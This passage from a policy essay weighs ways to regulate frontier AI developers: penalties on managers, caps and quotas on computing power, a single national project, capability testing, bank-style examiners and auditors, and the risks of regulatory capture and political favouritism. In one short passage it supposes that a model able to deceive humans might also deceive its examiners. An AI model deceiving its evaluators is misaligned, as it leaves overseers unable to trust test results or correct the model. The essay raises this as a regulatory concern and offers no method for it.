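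Penalties for individuals avoid part of this problem because the government can punish a manager without closing the company. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow ten-year bans from the industry (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Such a ban could worry an executive who expects to earn a bonus this year and leave before any accident.

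### Scarce chips and limits on computing power

Advanced chips are scarce, like radio frequencies, but companies can train models at the same time without interfering with each other. Prices can also decide who gets the chips, as Coase argued they could for frequencies. A chip shortage is therefore no reason for officials to choose who may develop AI, though developers' dependence on a few chip suppliers can help officials find and control them.

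A cap on chip holdings could reduce concentration, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If no company could own more than a tenth of the chips, at least ten companies would have to own some for all the chips to be in use. But many developers rent computing power, so a cap on ownership alone would let one developer rent from all ten. To keep several developers in the market, the government would also have to limit how much computing power each one uses.

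The SAFE draft contains something closer to a production quota. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Drug quotas use a stable unit, since a kilogram of oxycodone is as strong next year as it is now. Computing power, however, becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms for frontier models improve as fast as those for image classifiers did, a developer with a fixed computing allowance could improve its models as if its computing power grew by about 70 percent a year. To hold capabilities constant, CAISI would have to cut the allowance by about 42 percent every year, and developers would presumably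 fight each cut. Limiting capabilities directly would avoid this problem, but officials can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's capabilities.

How the government divides the allowance would decide whether newcomers could enter. If it bases each company's share on past use, a new developer gets almost nothing, like the drug manufacturer with no sales record described earlier. If it gives every company the same allowance, newcomers can enter, but each one adds to total computing power. The draft's timetable is also a difficulty, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

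### One national project

A government could go beyond licensing and combine frontier development into a single project, somewhat as France did with reactors. This would end the race between domestic companies, which, according to Koonin, is one of the races the historian Niall Ferguson considers dangerous. It would also avoid paying several companies to train similar models.

Most of the French savings from repetition would not carry over. France benefited when the same engineers built the same reactor again, whereas copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing and requires no practice. A single project could still learn from one training run to the next, but so could each of several competing companies.

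The risk of shared faults applies more strongly to AI. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* warns that if thousands of applications use the same model, attackers can exploit the same weakness in all of them. Ordinary mistakes can spread the same way. If every employer screens job applicants with the same model, one person may be rejected everywhere. During the corrosion crisis, France could at least keep most of its older reactors running. A developer can fix every copy on its own servers much faster than EDF could replace pipes, but only after someone finds the fault.

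A national project might also be hard to stop. France kept ordering reactors it did not need, partly to preserve its nuclear industry. A government would have similar reasons to keep an AI project going, and no rival developer could take over the work if a regulator closed the project.

### Whether a drug-style test could work

Koonin doubts that regulators can approve AI models the way they approve medicines. A medicine has a known composition and a mechanism that scientists can test, but a general-purpose model has too many uses and risks for one safety test, and it changes too quickly. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI is harder to detect, and while most countries gave up little by not building a bomb, a country that gave up AI would lose better medical diagnoses and new drugs. He therefore expects doctors, farmers and many others to oppose any lasting restraint.

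These objections are convincing against a general certificate of safety but weaker against tests for particular dangers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the June order creates the kind of government test that a mandatory system would need. Officials can test whether a model can break into a computer without predicting all its other uses. Some abilities, such as deception, are harder to test. Sanders and Casar want to ban models that can deceive humans, but such a model might also deceive its examiners.

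Commercial AI developers, like banks, have to attract customers, so a regulator can find them without the satellite images it might need to find a secret weapons program. Licensing could reach these companies even if it missed criminals and foreign governments. Whether that is enough depends on who is likely to cause the worst harm.

Casar objects to leaving these decisions to voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". His claim mostly holds for the older regimes, since even a Wi-Fi router needs certification before anyone can sell it. Sanders compares a possible AI disaster with Chernobyl or a global pandemic. If he is right about the scale, punishing a developer afterward would be too late, which is a good reason to check developers first. This doesn't justify limiting the number of developers, since ten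 could pass the same check.

### Bank examiners in AI companies

Koonin sees more merit in a proposal for bank-style examiners at AI companies. Examiners would talk continuously with a developer, read its confidential records and require changes before a problem became a public crisis. He wants developers to keep records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, but would not require approval before release. He warns that record-keeping could turn into "compliance theater".

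This proposal does not depend on restricting entry. The OCC examines national banks without limiting their number. A shortage of examiners is also a weak reason for a limit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. At six per company, thirty developers would need 180 evaluators. Finding that many qualified people might be difficult, but paying them would cost little compared with training frontier models.

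Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them, so METR's evaluators have more independence than an ordinary consultant. But bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change and can ultimately close it. Evaluators who work at a company's invitation can report what they find, but the company decides whether to act on it and whether to invite them back.

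In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

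Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, wants a law requiring independent monitors at every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). State laws are less intrusive so far. California, New York and Illinois have based their frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

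The FRONTIER Act would license the organizations that check developers, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That could move the entry problem to the auditing market. If only two organizations qualified, every developer that needed an audit would have to wait for one of them, and the government would find it hard to revoke either license. Examination also helps only if someone acts on the results. Canadian officials may have kept insolvent banks open in the 1930s, and officials who depend on an AI company could be just as lenient.

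### Capture by companies and pressure from officials

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* treats the AI industry's lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture. It also predicts that licensed companies would dismiss critics as outsiders who do not understand AI. The lobbying fits Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for more government oversight, and Schiff was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation".

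But companies can also want regulation because they fear what they are building. Several employees of leading developers endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause their own employers' most advanced work. Their support is hard to explain as an attempt to protect profits. OpenAI also said the government's control over access to GPT-5.6 should not become the long-term default.

The details companies lobby for are probably better evidence of their motives than their general support for rules. A company that wants safety has no obvious need for a rule that exempts its existing models, allocates computing power by past use, or lets it object to a rival's application, as drug manufacturers can.

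Some critics worry more about what officials could demand from developers. The James Madison Institute argues that if a company cannot earn revenue from a model until the White House approves it, an administration can extract concessions, including limits on speech. Broadcasters had a similar reason to please the officials who renewed their licenses. The Center for American Progress adds that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the government's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". With secret criteria, the administration could approve a favored company's model and hold back a competitor's.

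The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to require public disclosure, let companies challenge the restriction in court, and possibly give itself the power to overrule it. Clear published requirements would also help newcomers, who are less likely than large companies to have contacts in the White House.

But written requirements can become outdated quickly. A fixed definition of "advanced" AI would eventually cover many small developers whose models were no longer near the frontier. The Sanders–Casar bill would avoid this by letting the head of the new department change the definition as the technology improves. An official could also use that power to exempt a favored company or bring a rival under the rules.
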